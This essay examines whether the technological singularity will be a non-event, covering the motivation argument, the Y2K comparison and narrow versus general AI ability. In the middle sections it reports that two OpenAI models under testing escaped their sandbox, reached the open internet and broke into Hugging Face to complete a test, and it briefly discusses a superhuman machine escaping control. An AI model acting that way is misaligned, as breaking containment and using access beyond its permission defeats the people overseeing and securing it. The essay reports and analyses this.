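# Will the singularity be a non-event? The argument from machine ability without motivation

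## The argument and its premises

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast or too deep for people to predict or control. The idea dates from the 1950s. Most of the debate is about whether and when the singularity will come, but people also disagree about what effect it would have. Some expect a non-event, an announced turning point that passes with little visible effect, either because the threat was always small or because people averted it in time. In a 2018 newspaper essay, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed annihilation by AI among the threats that struck him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug", the date fault that many people feared would crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000.

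The argument holds that computers have long surpassed people at remembering and calculating, and life went on. It adds that a cleverer machine would still want nothing, so it would hurt nobody unless a person misused it. Opponents expect that machines with broad abilities will remake society, and think such machines could do harm without human-like wants or a malicious user. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because they mean different things by "singularity".

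### Three senses of the word

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that it applies there when the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. In discussions of technology, it has had at least three meanings.

The oldest meaning of "singularity" is progress too fast to foresee. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend the computer pioneer, soon after von Neumann's death in 1957. In it he recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. This singularity would come from technical progress in general and would not require a machine that thinks.

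In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, a mathematician at Oxford, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

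The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the modern use of the word "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the event as the arrival of minds greater than human ones. These might be computers, but large networks might also "wake up", people might join closely with machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which Vinge did not count as the singularity. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

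One of these can happen without another. Technology might outrun everyone's foresight without any superhuman mind, which would fit von Neumann's description but not Vinge's. Or a superhuman mind might arrive but find improving itself slow and difficult, so that Vinge's event happens without Good's explosion. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist Ramez Naam considers a case close to this one, in which digital minds at or above the human level have no ready way to bootstrap themselves upward. He refuses to call their arrival a singularity ("It's not a divide by zero moment"), but he does call it a big deal, so he doesn't believe it would be a non-event.

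The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, divides the meanings of "singularity" differently. He separates extremely fast technological development, superhuman AI, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. His division splits von Neumann's sense in two and leaves out Good's mechanism. Bostrom adds that a single author sometimes uses the term in different senses.

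### Whether it has already begun

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that the singularity had arrived or nearly arrived. Elon Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in its "foothills", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The same article reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". In late July Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity."

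ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted Altman's remark to mean that AI can now improve itself and so bring about rapid progress, which is roughly Good's idea. A day later, Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) interpreted the singularity in the same remark as the point where progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it, which is nearer to von Neumann's idea. The newspaper added that Altman expects a gradual change with no single dramatic breakthrough.

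The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, answered within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026). He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then tried several definitions himself. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he says we are not there, because people can still switch the systems off. If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil has described it, he says we are plainly not there. If it means that we can no longer foresee the future, he doubts that we have reached that point either. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human should manage, taken from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier. By his count, the systems of July 2026 could do no more than two.

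Marcus answers no every time, but on largely unrelated grounds. The off switch bears on control, and the list of ten tasks bears on superhuman ability. The next model could change the score on that list without affecting the off switch. He argues least about the foresight sense, offering only one sentence and an entrepreneur's post that calls the recent talk nothing more than PR. Foresight is von Neumann's sense, and somebody who uses the word as von Neumann did could accept everything else in Marcus's post and still think that Altman had a point.

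Marcus thinks superintelligence may come one day, though most likely not in this decade, and warns that it could be out of our control unless work on AI safety improves radically. His doubts are about timing, so he differs from people who expect a non-event, who think the effects will be small whenever it comes.

### The four premises

Written out, their argument runs as follows.

1. Machines have beaten people at recall and calculation for decades, and society absorbed it.
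2. Further gains in machine ability will not add up to a general transformation of society.
3. Ability does not bring motivation. A machine can become very capable without coming to want anything.
4. A system without motivation does harm only if someone misuses it.

The conclusion is that the singularity will be a non-event and that misuse is the only risk.

The first premise is about the past, and people were already asserting its factual half in the 1960s. Good, in a line quoted on the website organism.earth, gave machines the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* similarly says that a basic calculator is already far better than any human at arithmetic.

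Narrow ability is skill at one kind of task. A calculator has it, and so did Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An essay in Prospect (2026) points out that IBM had built Deep Blue for that one job. General ability is skill across many kinds of task, including tasks the system wasn't built or trained for. An ordinary office worker, for example, can draft a letter, sort out a billing dispute and learn new software from a colleague's explanation. The history in premise 1 covers only narrow ability. Premise 2 is a forecast, and it must also hold for general ability if machines come to have it.

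Pinker gives the best-known reasons for that forecast. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from one of his books, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of its own domain. On this view, we should not expect a single general power that grows until it can solve any problem. He called the AI systems of the 2010s idiot savants, with little ability to solve problems outside their set task, and he thought AI would develop incrementally, as other technologies do, with testing and constant adjustment. Vinge gave one of the fuller descriptions of a world without a singularity, though he did not expect that outcome. In his scenario, engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further hardware, and performance would level off. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".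 Vinge supposed that people would look back on this period as a golden age and also as the end of progress.

Premise 3 turns on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and motivation, which is what it is trying or wanting to do. A car's navigation system can work out the fastest way to the airport and has no wish to go there. Pinker puts it in one sentence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his account people confuse the two because natural selection, a competitive process, gave our own species its intelligence bundled with a taste for dominating rivals and piling up resources. A designed system need not come with the bundle. He compares the fear of power-hungry AI to a worry that jet planes, having outflown the eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. (The word "motivation" can cover a felt desire or only the steady pursuit of some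 outcome, and the argument as people usually give it does not say which.)

A famous line by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), can be cited for premise 4. He wrote that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes this with approval. But Wiener is an awkward source for the premise, because the same essay also quotes his warning that a machine able to learn is not obliged to decide as we would have decided, or in ways we could accept.

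Pinker does not rely on premise 4 either. He considers an AI that is told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level and floods a town to do so. Nobody in this example intends harm, and the AI has no desire for power. He replies that people clever enough to build such a system would test it before handing over control, and that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what they had meant. This argument is about competent engineering, and it would be just as strong or weak if the machine had desires of its own. The *Prospect* essay lists problems that don't depend on malice, including lost jobs and energy-hungry data centres, before it warns of what AI could do "in the hands of malign actors". The four premises are therefore a composite. Each has serious defenders, and Pinker comes close to holding all four, but he reaches the conclusion by a somewhat different argument.

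Premise 1 supports premise 2 but does not prove it, because the inference that society will cope easily with later gains is an extrapolation from how easily it coped with earlier ones. The step from premise 3 to premise 4 relies on a further claim, usually left unstated, that very capable systems will in fact have no motivation from any source. According to premise 3, wants do not arrive along with ability, but they might still come from somewhere else, such as the designers or the training. Premise 4 covers only systems that have no motivation at all.

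### Two separate questions

Premises 1 and 2 are about how much AI will change society, and premises 3 and 4 are about where any danger would come from. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways, and each combination is coherent.

| | Dangerous without misuse | Not dangerous without misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformative** | A superhuman machine that is nobody's tool, as Vinge expected | Machines with no wants that do most office and research work, exactly as people instruct them |
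| **Not transformative** | AI models that hack another company during a test, though nobody told them to | A chess computer such as Deep Blue |

Vinge belongs at the top left. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins, and that human extinction was one possible result.

The example at the bottom left is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the abilities of two of its models. According to a company statement reported by ABC News, the models escaped their closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Marcus stresses that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise and that the usual safeguards were off. Two Sydney professors quoted in The Week call the incident a gross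 failure of security governance. Both descriptions fit an accident rather than misuse, which is harm that somebody intends. The incident also made no visible difference to society in the week that followed.

People most often overlook the top right corner. Suppose firms hand their bookkeeping, contract drafting and laboratory planning to software that has no wants and does nothing until someone gives it an instruction. Wages would still change, whole professions might shrink, and young people choosing what to study would face different prospects. Machines could therefore transform an economy even if premise 3 is true. Whether this example belongs in the right-hand column depends on what counts as danger. Someone who regards mass unemployment as a harm in itself would move it to the left-hand column, even though the machines still have no wants.

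People who expect a non-event predict the bottom-right outcome. They need premise 2 to establish the bottom row and premises 3 and 4 to establish the right-hand column, and establishing one doesn't establish the other. A critic could likewise show that AI will transform society without showing that it is dangerous, or that an AI system can do harm unprompted without showing that the harm will be large. The only dependence between the two is one-way and concerns misuse. Misuse on a large enough scale would itself be an event, and premises 3 and 4 don't limit how much damage someone could do with a very capable machine, so the calm half of the conclusion rests entirely on premise 2.

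## Y2K and what the comparison proves

People who compare AI with the Y2K bug appeal to a shared memory that nothing much seemed to happen on 1 January 2000, after years of warnings. Whether this helps their case depends on why nothing much happened, and the people who worked on the problem or studied it never agreed on the reason.

### A two-digit shortcut

Suppose a program calculates people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, and stores only the last two digits of each. In 1999, it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. A year later, it calculates 00 − 50 = −50. The historian Zachary Loeb (2026) uses this example in *New Initials, Old Issues*, and adds that a system given such a number might carry on regardless, fill its database with nonsense, or stop. It was nearly impossible to predict which a given system would do.

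Storing years as two digits had been sensible in the 1960s, when computer memory was expensive and data often sat on 80-column punched cards. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he ran the US Federal Reserve. Greenspan had been proud of the space he saved, and it never occurred to him that anyone would still be running the programs decades later. Official standards then adopted the practice. A US federal standard of 1968 specified six-digit dates, with two digits for the year, and an American national standard of 1971 also allowed two-digit years. Both included qualifications about when the short form was suitable.

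According to Loeb, the computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971, urging "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in 2000 because the date would be ambiguous. Few people outside computing took much notice until the mid-1990s.

Programmers could fix the problem in two main ways. They could store all four digits, which was reliable but meant changing every file and every connected program together. Or they could leave the data alone and add a rule that treated 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Under that rule, the age calculation becomes 2000 − 1950 = 50. The second repair was cheaper, but it stops working once dates pass the end of the chosen range.

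### What it cost and what failed

Organisations had no agreed way of counting what they spent on Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected estimates from two government bodies, two research firms and a journalist.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
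| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Thomas estimates that Y2K cost between $300 billion and $500 billion worldwide, but warns that the evidence is poor. Pinker's worldwide figure is $100 billion, roughly what the Commerce Department estimated for the United States alone.

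The Senate committee knew of hundreds of computer problems around the new year, most of them quickly fixed and none seriously disruptive. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The committee could not verify every incident or be sure that Y2K had caused each one. It thought the full extent of the problems would probably never become public, because firms had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed.

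*Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes several more serious failures. The Pentagon could not process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems, and did not fully restore the system until 3 January. According to Thomas, a botched Y2K repair caused this failure, so it is poor evidence of what the bug would have done by itself. Equipment that warns of dangerous winds near airports failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in bad weather. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

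The most serious case in Thomas's lecture took longer to discover. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system in nine British hospitals began getting women's dates of birth wrong, after working perfectly for a decade. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a child with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition. The software caused this harm even though it had no motive and nobody had misused it.

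### The places that did not prepare

Pinker was in New Zealand, one of the first countries to reach the new year, and called his family to report that all was well. His case rests on the many other countries and small businesses that had taken their chances rather than spend heavily on fixes, and still had no problems. His explanation is that very few programs both contained the bug and did much arithmetic with the current year.

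In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) reports that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that its head estimated late that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and observers abroad thought even those efforts inadequate. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but Europe was fine when the date arrived.

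The Senate committee's forecast of Y2K's effects abroad was wrong. In early 1999 it expected no more than "a bump in the road" at home, according to the summary in Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, and thought the most serious effects would probably come abroad. A year later it called the low level of disruption there "somewhat surprising".

Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that most organisations should have followed a policy of "fix on failure", mending faults as they appeared. He thinks people could have known this by the middle of 1999. By then many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year without significant trouble. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of all failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical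 system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

People who did the repairs answer by listing the faults they found. Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, describes a Swedish nuclear plant that set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 in a test. The computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering. GAO reports that the share of the US government's critical systems that could handle the new date rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999.

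These examples show that the fault was real, but not that it was everywhere. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery. About a tenth of them used dates at all, and 4 per cent of that tenth, or about three computers, had a problem. Earlier forecasts had put the failure rate of embedded chips, the ones built into devices such as lifts and pumps, at 2 to 3 per cent. Testing in late 1999 lowered that figure to 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate committee. The frightening stories about stopped lifts and frozen water pumps had depended heavily on those chips failing.

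Thomas replies that the early starters rescued late ones such as Italy. They had made suppliers correct their products, and they had paid for the development of automatic tools that cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Italy also spent money of its own. International Data Corporation estimated that Italians spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone, or about $97 for each telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The Senate committee suspected that outsiders had underestimated how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999. It added that many organisations had turned their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad had problems and were too embarrassed to mention them.

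Quiggin was unconvinced by the argument about late starters. He argued that if safety required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have borrowed that work from America. If Italy could borrow it, Australia could have done the same and saved most of its estimated A$12 billion. This reply works better for device-by-device checking than for the repair of large programs, where cheap tools would have helped a latecomer.

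Small firms are a better test than Italy, since many of them did little to prepare. The Senate committee listed malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of France's small businesses. If that unverified figure is roughly right, Pinker's claim that the unprepared had no problems is too strong. They had problems, fixed them and kept trading, which is what Quiggin would have advised.

Both men have a stake in the answer, since Quiggin dismissed the scare in the Australian press in 1999 and Thomas helped to run the repair business. Still, they agree more than their tone suggests. Quiggin makes an exception for critical systems that have to run without a break. Thomas admits that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared. Most likely, programmers prevented some serious failures in large organisations, much of the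 money spent elsewhere was unnecessary, and a general collapse was never close. The conclusion cannot be much firmer than that, because hardly anyone checked. Australia's only official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that both camps were still claiming victory.

### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

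Pinker likens the Y2K programmers to a man who sells elephant repellent and takes the credit when no elephants appear. A critic in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* tells the same joke about tigers. But a precaution that works, such as a good vaccine, also removes the evidence that anyone needed it, which is known as the prevention paradox.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that somebody in December 1999 gives even odds to two possibilities, that the threat is small, and that it is large but programmers have repaired it. If the threat is small, the chance of a quiet new year is 0.95. If it is large but repaired, the chance is 0.8, since repairs can miss things. The new year is quiet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the threat was small:

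(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.54

So the quiet new year raises this person's probability only from 0.50 to 0.54, because it was likely under both possibilities.

The quiet in unprepared places also counts as evidence. Its probability is 0.9 if the threat was small but only 0.2 if it was large, because nobody there had done the repairs.

(0.475 × 0.9) ÷ (0.475 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.4275 ÷ 0.5075 ≈ 0.84

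Nearly all the change in the answer comes from the unprepared, which is why Quiggin and Thomas argue so much about Italy. They are in effect disputing the 0.2. Somebody who believes cheap tools and late spending protected the stragglers might raise it to 0.6, which would lower the answer from 0.84 to 0.64.

Some precaution can be justified even against a threat that proves small, because people have to decide before they know how large it is. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) treat Y2K as an unexpected case of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger without waiting for full scientific certainty. They note that the companies and governments behind the Y2K effort routinely opposed the same principle when the danger was global warming. Quiggin answers that precaution need not mean driving a risk to zero, and that a vigorous effort on critical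 systems would have been enough. He argues that few people said so at the time because managers who skipped the repairs could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything broke, while those who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing did.

### Who would be AI's Italy?

A few quiet years with AI would raise the same difficulty. Developers could credit their safety work, sceptics could say there had never been a threat, and the lack of incidents would fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require evidence from developers who run equally capable systems with few precautions, as the counterpart of the unprepared countries.

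To a limited extent, AI systems already run without safeguards. Some companies publish models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and companies sometimes switch safeguards off for a test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the usual safeguards, so at least one unguarded case has caused trouble. If unguarded systems caused no more trouble than guarded ones for years, that would be real evidence for a non-event.

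A calm record with today's AI models would still be weaker evidence than Italy's experience with Y2K. Italian computers had the same fault as Australian ones and met the same date, whereas the most serious warnings about AI concern systems more capable than any now running, and today's record is little evidence about those. A payroll failure in Naples would also have left Sydney unharmed, so each country could learn from the others' experience. If a superhuman machine escaped human control somewhere, as Vinge feared, there might be no unaffected country left to learn from it.

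Y2K was also unusually easy to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury thought this set it apart from most economic disturbances because firms had time to arrange alternatives. Everyone also knew the fault, and engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward. The repair was tedious, and a consultant quoted in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) said that it was "not rocket science" and that its complexity lay in its size. Nobody was trying to make the fault worse while others repaired it, whereas AI companies compete to make their systems more capable.

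These differences mainly weaken the hopeful version of the comparison, in which AI is a real danger that competent people will deal with in time, as they did with Y2K. That success depended on a deadline, a test and a known repair, and the AI dangers people fear most have no equivalent. However, a sceptic can argue that the lack of a test makes the case for alarm about AI weaker than it was for Y2K, which still came to little. Nobody can demonstrate human extinction by AI the way any doubter in 1998 could set a clock forward and watch a program fail.

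Pinker thinks Y2K shows only that people are prone to technological panics, not that every warning of catastrophe is a false alarm. He considers AI a false alarm because of his arguments about motivation and testing. If those arguments fail, the comparison with Y2K is not enough to support his conclusion.

### The record of false alarms

Y2K is one of many disasters that people expected technology to bring. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, covers nuclear war, poisoned and exhausted land, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation has survived so far. The essay traces this kind of fear to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. The general public had no similar fear in the nineteenth century, though some intellectuals worried that the coal would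 run out. If people have this fear whatever the technology, then their fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

The record of failed predictions is a fair reason to start from a low probability, but it can't settle the final estimate. Palladium's essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record must have failed, however likely the next one is to come true. This doesn't apply to lesser catastrophes, which leave survivors. The record also mixes imaginary threats with threats that people reduced. Pinker separates the two, calling nuclear war and climate change real and unsolved, and crediting deliberate effort with an 85 per cent cut in nuclear arsenals. Counting the absence of a nuclear war as another false alarm overlooks the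 efforts that may have helped prevent it, which is another case of the prevention paradox.

Pinker also argues that needless worry can do harm. He says false alarms can themselves be catastrophic and cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by weapons that Saddam Hussein might have been developing. He adds that people have limited attention, and that exotic dangers draw it away from ordinary ones. Both points bear on how people should respond to a doubtful threat but don't show how likely it is.

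### A non-event in a changed society

Pinker's comparison is about annihilation, so it leaves open how much AI will change society. Y2K revealed a large change that had already happened. Loeb thinks people met the challenge successfully, and reads the episode as the moment when governments discovered how much they had come to depend on computers. At the first hearing on Y2K in the US House of Representatives, in 1996, witnesses already described it as an infrastructure problem that could affect water, electricity, telephones and banks. By the end of the century, people who never thought of themselves as computer users relied all day on computers, and on choices programmers had made decades earlier to save a little memory.

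Loeb expects something similar from AI. Banks, telephone companies and the oil and gas industry are building it into their routines to save money, and people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it anyway. He would rather ask which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years than argue about doomsday.

Y2K is a problem for the claim that society simply absorbed machines that could calculate better than people. The computers of 1999 had only narrow abilities, and most did little more than store records and do sums. Even so, people had reorganized payrolls, hospitals, airports and power grids around them so thoroughly that leaving two digits out of the year became an issue presidents had to address.

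## From superhuman recall and calculation to general ability

The first premise of the argument for a non-event is about machines with narrow ability, such as calculators, databases and game-playing programs. Their history is a guide to more capable AI only if general ability differs from theirs only in degree.

### What the early machines left to people

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers almost instantly, but the person holding it has to work out that a question about a household budget calls for subtraction. A database can find one customer's record among ten million, but people chose beforehand what to record about customers. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of possible chess moves and scored the resulting positions by criteria from IBM's programmers and their chess advisers. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*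 in 2011, seemed broader because a clue could be about anything, but it only matched short clues to short answers.

In each case, people did the work that required general ability. They noticed a problem, decided what kind of problem it was, put it into a form the machine could use, and judged whether the answer made sense. Faster chips and larger memories did not enable the machine to do any of this.

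In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation, the physicist David Deutsch explains that an ordinary computer is very nearly a universal machine. Given the right program, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The main obstacle was a lack of the knowledge that would have to go into a program for general intelligence, rather than a lack of hardware.

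In the 1980s engineers tried to supply such knowledge by hand. They built "expert systems", in which human specialists wrote down the rules of their trade for a computer to follow. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how these systems failed in unfamiliar situations. The specialists relied on common sense without being aware of it, so they never wrote it down.

### Easy things are hard

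The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. In his explanation, which Mitchell also quotes, seeing and moving draw on a billion years of evolution, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Moravec saw deliberate reasoning as only a thin layer on top of these older abilities.

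If Moravec is right, human standards of difficulty are a poor guide to a machine's progress. Chess is hard for us, so a machine that wins at chess looks close to outthinking us, even if it could not find its way across a crowded room. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on one family of abstract puzzles, similarly reports that how hard people find a puzzle does not predict how hard AI systems find it.

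Part of the paradox is now out of date. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest things for machines to do, but ChatGPT was conversing fluently by the end of 2022. Robots have improved more slowly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but a production line is far more orderly than a family kitchen.

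### The first-step fallacy

People have often described narrow successes as the first step towards general AI. Commentators said it of Deep Blue, IBM said something close to it of Watson, and in 2020 the language model GPT-3 was called a "step toward general intelligence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, the belief that AI researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

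The first of Mitchell's four fallacies about AI is this same mistake of believing that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She is criticizing people who expect human-level AI soon, but her criticism applies equally to people who expect a non-event because society took calculators and chess programs calmly. That calm is at least some evidence of how people would react to a machine with general ability if calculators and chess programs were early steps on a continuum towards it, but very little evidence if they weren't.

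A sceptic therefore has to argue either that general AI would continue what computers have done since the 1950s, with effects we have already seen, or, with Dreyfus, that narrow successes do not bring machines close to general ability. The second position is consistent with a non-event, but only because it denies that general ability will come. It does not rely on the claim that society absorbed calculators well.

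### Pinker's gadgets

Pinker takes the second position. In the 2018 extract in Popular Science, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "barely coherent" concept and said he knew of no projects to build it. He pictured intelligence as a set of gadgets because people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, one domain at a time. A doctor's knowledge of drugs comes from trials on patients, and fast thinking cannot replace those trials. He had good examples from the AI of the time. A photo-captioning program had labelled an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and game-playing programs failed if anyone made a small change to the scoring rules.

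He kept this view after ChatGPT appeared. In the conversation with Deutsch, he asked whether anyone still hoped that ChatGPT would eventually drive a car. He said he saw no reason to want one system that does everything, such as a machine that both flies across the Atlantic and performs brain surgery, when specialisation is so much more efficient.

Deutsch answered by giving his washing machine as an example. Half a century ago, its electronics would have been a custom circuit that could only run washing machines. Now it contains a general-purpose chip, because programming a cheap one costs less than designing a special one. Pinker replied that it would still be foolish to play video games on it. Both have a point, and the disagreement is mostly about cost. A general system can be worse than a specialized one at every task and still be the better choice if nobody has to build the specialized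 ones. Deutsch's argument doesn't show that anyone is close to building a general mind, and he said at the time that he saw no sign of one.

A more basic problem with using the gadget view to support premise 2 is that the view is about how intelligence is put together, while premise 2 is about what machines will be able to do. A single system that contained ten thousand gadgets and usually picked the right one could draft letters, sort out billing disputes and learn new software. Its users would not care whether it had one general power or ten thousand small ones. The gadget view implies slow and patchy progress only if engineers have to build each gadget separately, as they mostly did in 2018.

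### Many tasks from one training process

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gives it a passage of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The program repeats this over a vast amount of text, which includes translations, legal arguments, recipes, proofs and computer code. A network that predicts all of these well acquires some skill at each, without anyone building a separate module for translation or law.

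*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites an early paper on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, that showed it solving novel tasks across mathematics, coding, medicine and law, which Pinker's idiot savants could not have done. But a system that succeeds at many kinds of familiar task may still fail at an unfamiliar one. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, argues that language models trained only in this way retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and cannot handle even elementary tasks if they are unlike anything they have seen.

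The foundation attributes the change to reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. They do well in subjects, such as programming and mathematics, that the underlying model knows enough about and where answers can be clearly checked. This restores part of Pinker's argument, since somebody still has to collect the knowledge and build the checks for each new field. The foundation adds that human reasoning, unlike that of the models, is not bound by domain knowledge. That seems to overstate human ability, because few people reason well about quantum physics without having studied it.

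### Worse than a database

The new systems lack the old machines' reliability in calculation and recall. A calculator follows an exact procedure for multiplication and gets the right answer every time, but a language model working without tools predicts the digits and can make mistakes on a long multiplication. The model also reconstructs facts from its training and may get them wrong, whereas a database returns the stored record or reports that there isn't one.

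Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured several of these abilities separately. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they adapted tests from the leading psychological theory of human mental abilities, which is based on a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities counts for ten points. The paper has more than thirty authors, including Marcus, who has publicly doubted the singularity, and people far more worried about AI than he is.

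| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

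Both models earned full marks for arithmetic, but the standard was an educated adult's ability, not a calculator's. In a typical question, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red ones, and the model must work out how many pens she has in total. Both models did much worse on recall. Four of the points for retrieving memories depend on not making things up, and neither model got any of them. One test question is about the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, such as a person's name from the day before.

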